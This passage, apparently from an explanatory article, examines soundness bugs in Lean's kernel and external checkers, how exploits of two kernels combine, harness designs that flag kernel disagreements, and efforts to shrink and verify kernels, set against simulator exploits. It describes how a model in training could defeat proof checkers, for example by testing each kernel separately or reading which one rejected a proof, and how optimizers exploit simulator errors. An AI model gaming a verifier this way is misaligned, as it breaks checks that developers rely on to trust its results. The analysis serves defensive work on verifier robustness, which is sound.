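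Combining the bugs may be the hardest part. An attacker can't simply put two exploits in one file, because each kernel would reject the exploit meant for the other. Kumar could combine his two bugs because the argument that Lean's kernel skipped could hold almost anything, including an expression that triggered nanoda's bug. The Lean Language Reference warns that the Lean bug could be combined in this way with other, unrelated bugs in external checkers. Two bugs that cause checkers to misjudge different kinds of expression might not combine at all.

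By contrast, when two kernels make the same mistake, as Lean's and nanoda did with the test for propositions, an agent doesn't have to combine separate bugs. One attempt in a million that exploits the shared bug is enough to defeat both kernels.

So de Moura's argument is strong against a blind search that sees only the joint verdict of two up-to-date kernels. It is much weaker against a person or model with copies of both kernels, who can test each bug separately. Kumar and his AI assistant were in that position. A model in training could be too, if it can run the kernels during an attempt, gets partial credit for passing one of them, or sees an error message that shows which one rejected the proof.

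Developers can keep most of this information to themselves. In the example, about one attempt in 500,000 makes the kernels disagree, so a blind search that needed 10¹² attempts to defeat both would first cause about two million disagreements. If the harness reports the first disagreement to a person and doesn't reward the model for it, the developers will probably learn about a bug within the first million or so attempts. This would address GasStationManager's complaint that training rewards models for breaking the checker without notifying anyone. It wouldn't help with a shared bug, because the kernels would agree. Some alarms would also be false, since Nanoda, for example, failed to give the expected answer on two of the Arena's 150 valid proofs.

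### Shrinking and verifying the kernel

After the Collatz case, Paulson asked in the title of a post on his blog, Machine Logic, why everything is in the kernel. Unlike Isabelle's kernel, Lean's handles inductive types itself. Lean's designers had also wanted a small kernel. Carneiro writes that Lean's simpler foundations and multiple external checkers were advertised from the beginning as reasons it would avoid Rocq's soundness problems.

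The bugs of 2026 partly support Paulson's criticism. Of the eight soundness problems that Lean's developers fixed that summer, two were in the code for nested inductive types. One was the phantom-parameter bug, and the other, described in Lean's notes for version 4.33.0, let a user's definition clash with a name that the kernel generated for its private copies. The comparison shortcut led to unsoundness through the rules that the kernel generates for a new inductive type. The faulty test for propositions did so through projections from records, which are also inductive types in Lean. A kernel without inductive types might have avoided about half of the eight problems. It could still have had the missing check on opaque declarations or the overflow in Lean's runtime.

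Breitner's lean-inductive-models is a step toward getting that benefit without redesigning Lean. It translates inductive types into simpler forms after Lean has created them, so that a checker can verify the result with simpler rules. It caught both of OpenAI's exploits of the comparison shortcut. The Arena entry ind-models got every scored test right and needed only 7% more processor time than the official kernel to check Mathlib. Users still have to trust that the translated type matches the original, and trust the rest of the checker that does the final check.

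Lean's developers have also added a check to the official kernel, which used to install the rules it generated for a new type without checking them. According to Lean (2026), version 4.34.0 checks that each rule produces a result of the right type. This would stop a bad rule even if nobody had found the bug that produced it.

A more ambitious approach is verification, which means proving that the kernel has no such bugs. For Lean, this requires proving two things. The first is that everything the program accepts follows from the written rules of Lean's logic. The second is that those rules can't lead to a contradiction, which mathematicians prove by building a model of them in set theory with some extra assumptions. Both bugs in Kumar's disproof were programming mistakes, which would make the first claim false.

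Carneiro and other contributors have proved the first theorem for parts of lean4lean and are working on the rest. Nested inductive types, where lean4lean had inherited the phantom-parameter bug, are among the last parts without a proof. The work also needs a complete set of written rules to compare the program with, but some parts of Lean are so far defined only by what the kernel accepts.

Even with a finished proof about lean4lean, users would still have to trust other software. Lean would check that proof, so a bug in Lean's official kernel could in principle validate a faulty one. That risk is limited, because an honest proof is unlikely to trigger a kernel bug by accident, and other kernels can check it too. But lean4lean runs as compiled code, so its users also depend on Lean's compiler and runtime. The overflow bug was in the runtime, which a proof about the checking rules would not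 cover.

Candle, which Kumar helped write, closes more of this gap. It is a version of HOL Light that has been proved correct down to the machine code the processor runs. Its users still trust the processor, the formal description of how it behaves, and HOL4, the proof assistant that checked the correctness proof. Candle also can't read Lean proofs directly. It uses HOL Light's simpler logic, so someone would have to translate them, and an error in translating the statement could leave Candle with a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

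None of these methods can show whether a theorem means what its readers think it means. Max and Thomas want people to treat new definitions in a formal proof as warily as new axioms.

### Patching a kernel and patching a simulator

A simulator's developers can't remove every fault, because a simulator is an approximation and some behavior will always get a result that real physics wouldn't give. Under the Euler method, the simulated spring gains energy at a rate of about hω² per second, where h is the time step and ω sets how fast the spring vibrates. Halving h halves that rate, but an optimizer can restore it by making the spring vibrate 41% faster, which doubles ω². A better method of computing motion can remove this particular gain, but it will have errors of its own at high enough speeds. Each patch moves the exploit further from normal behavior.

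A kernel doesn't have this problem, because a program can follow an exact set of rules without error. Every correct patch brings the kernel closer to doing so. The repair also lasts, since developers can add the false proof to a collection like the Arena's and test every later version on it. But a patch can miss related bugs, as happened three times with template polymorphism in Coq, and developers keep adding features and faster algorithms that may have new bugs.

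Patching a simulator is also more likely to disrupt honest work than patching a proof checker's kernel. A change to a simulator's time step or contact forces slightly alters every movement, so a controller that had learned to walk without exploiting anything may fall over and need retraining. A kernel patch that only closes a soundness hole should not affect valid proofs. Developers can confirm this by rechecking Mathlib, and a company that has stored its model's proofs can recheck those too. Any proof that passed the old kernel and fails the new one is worth examining, because it may be an exploit that nobody noticed.
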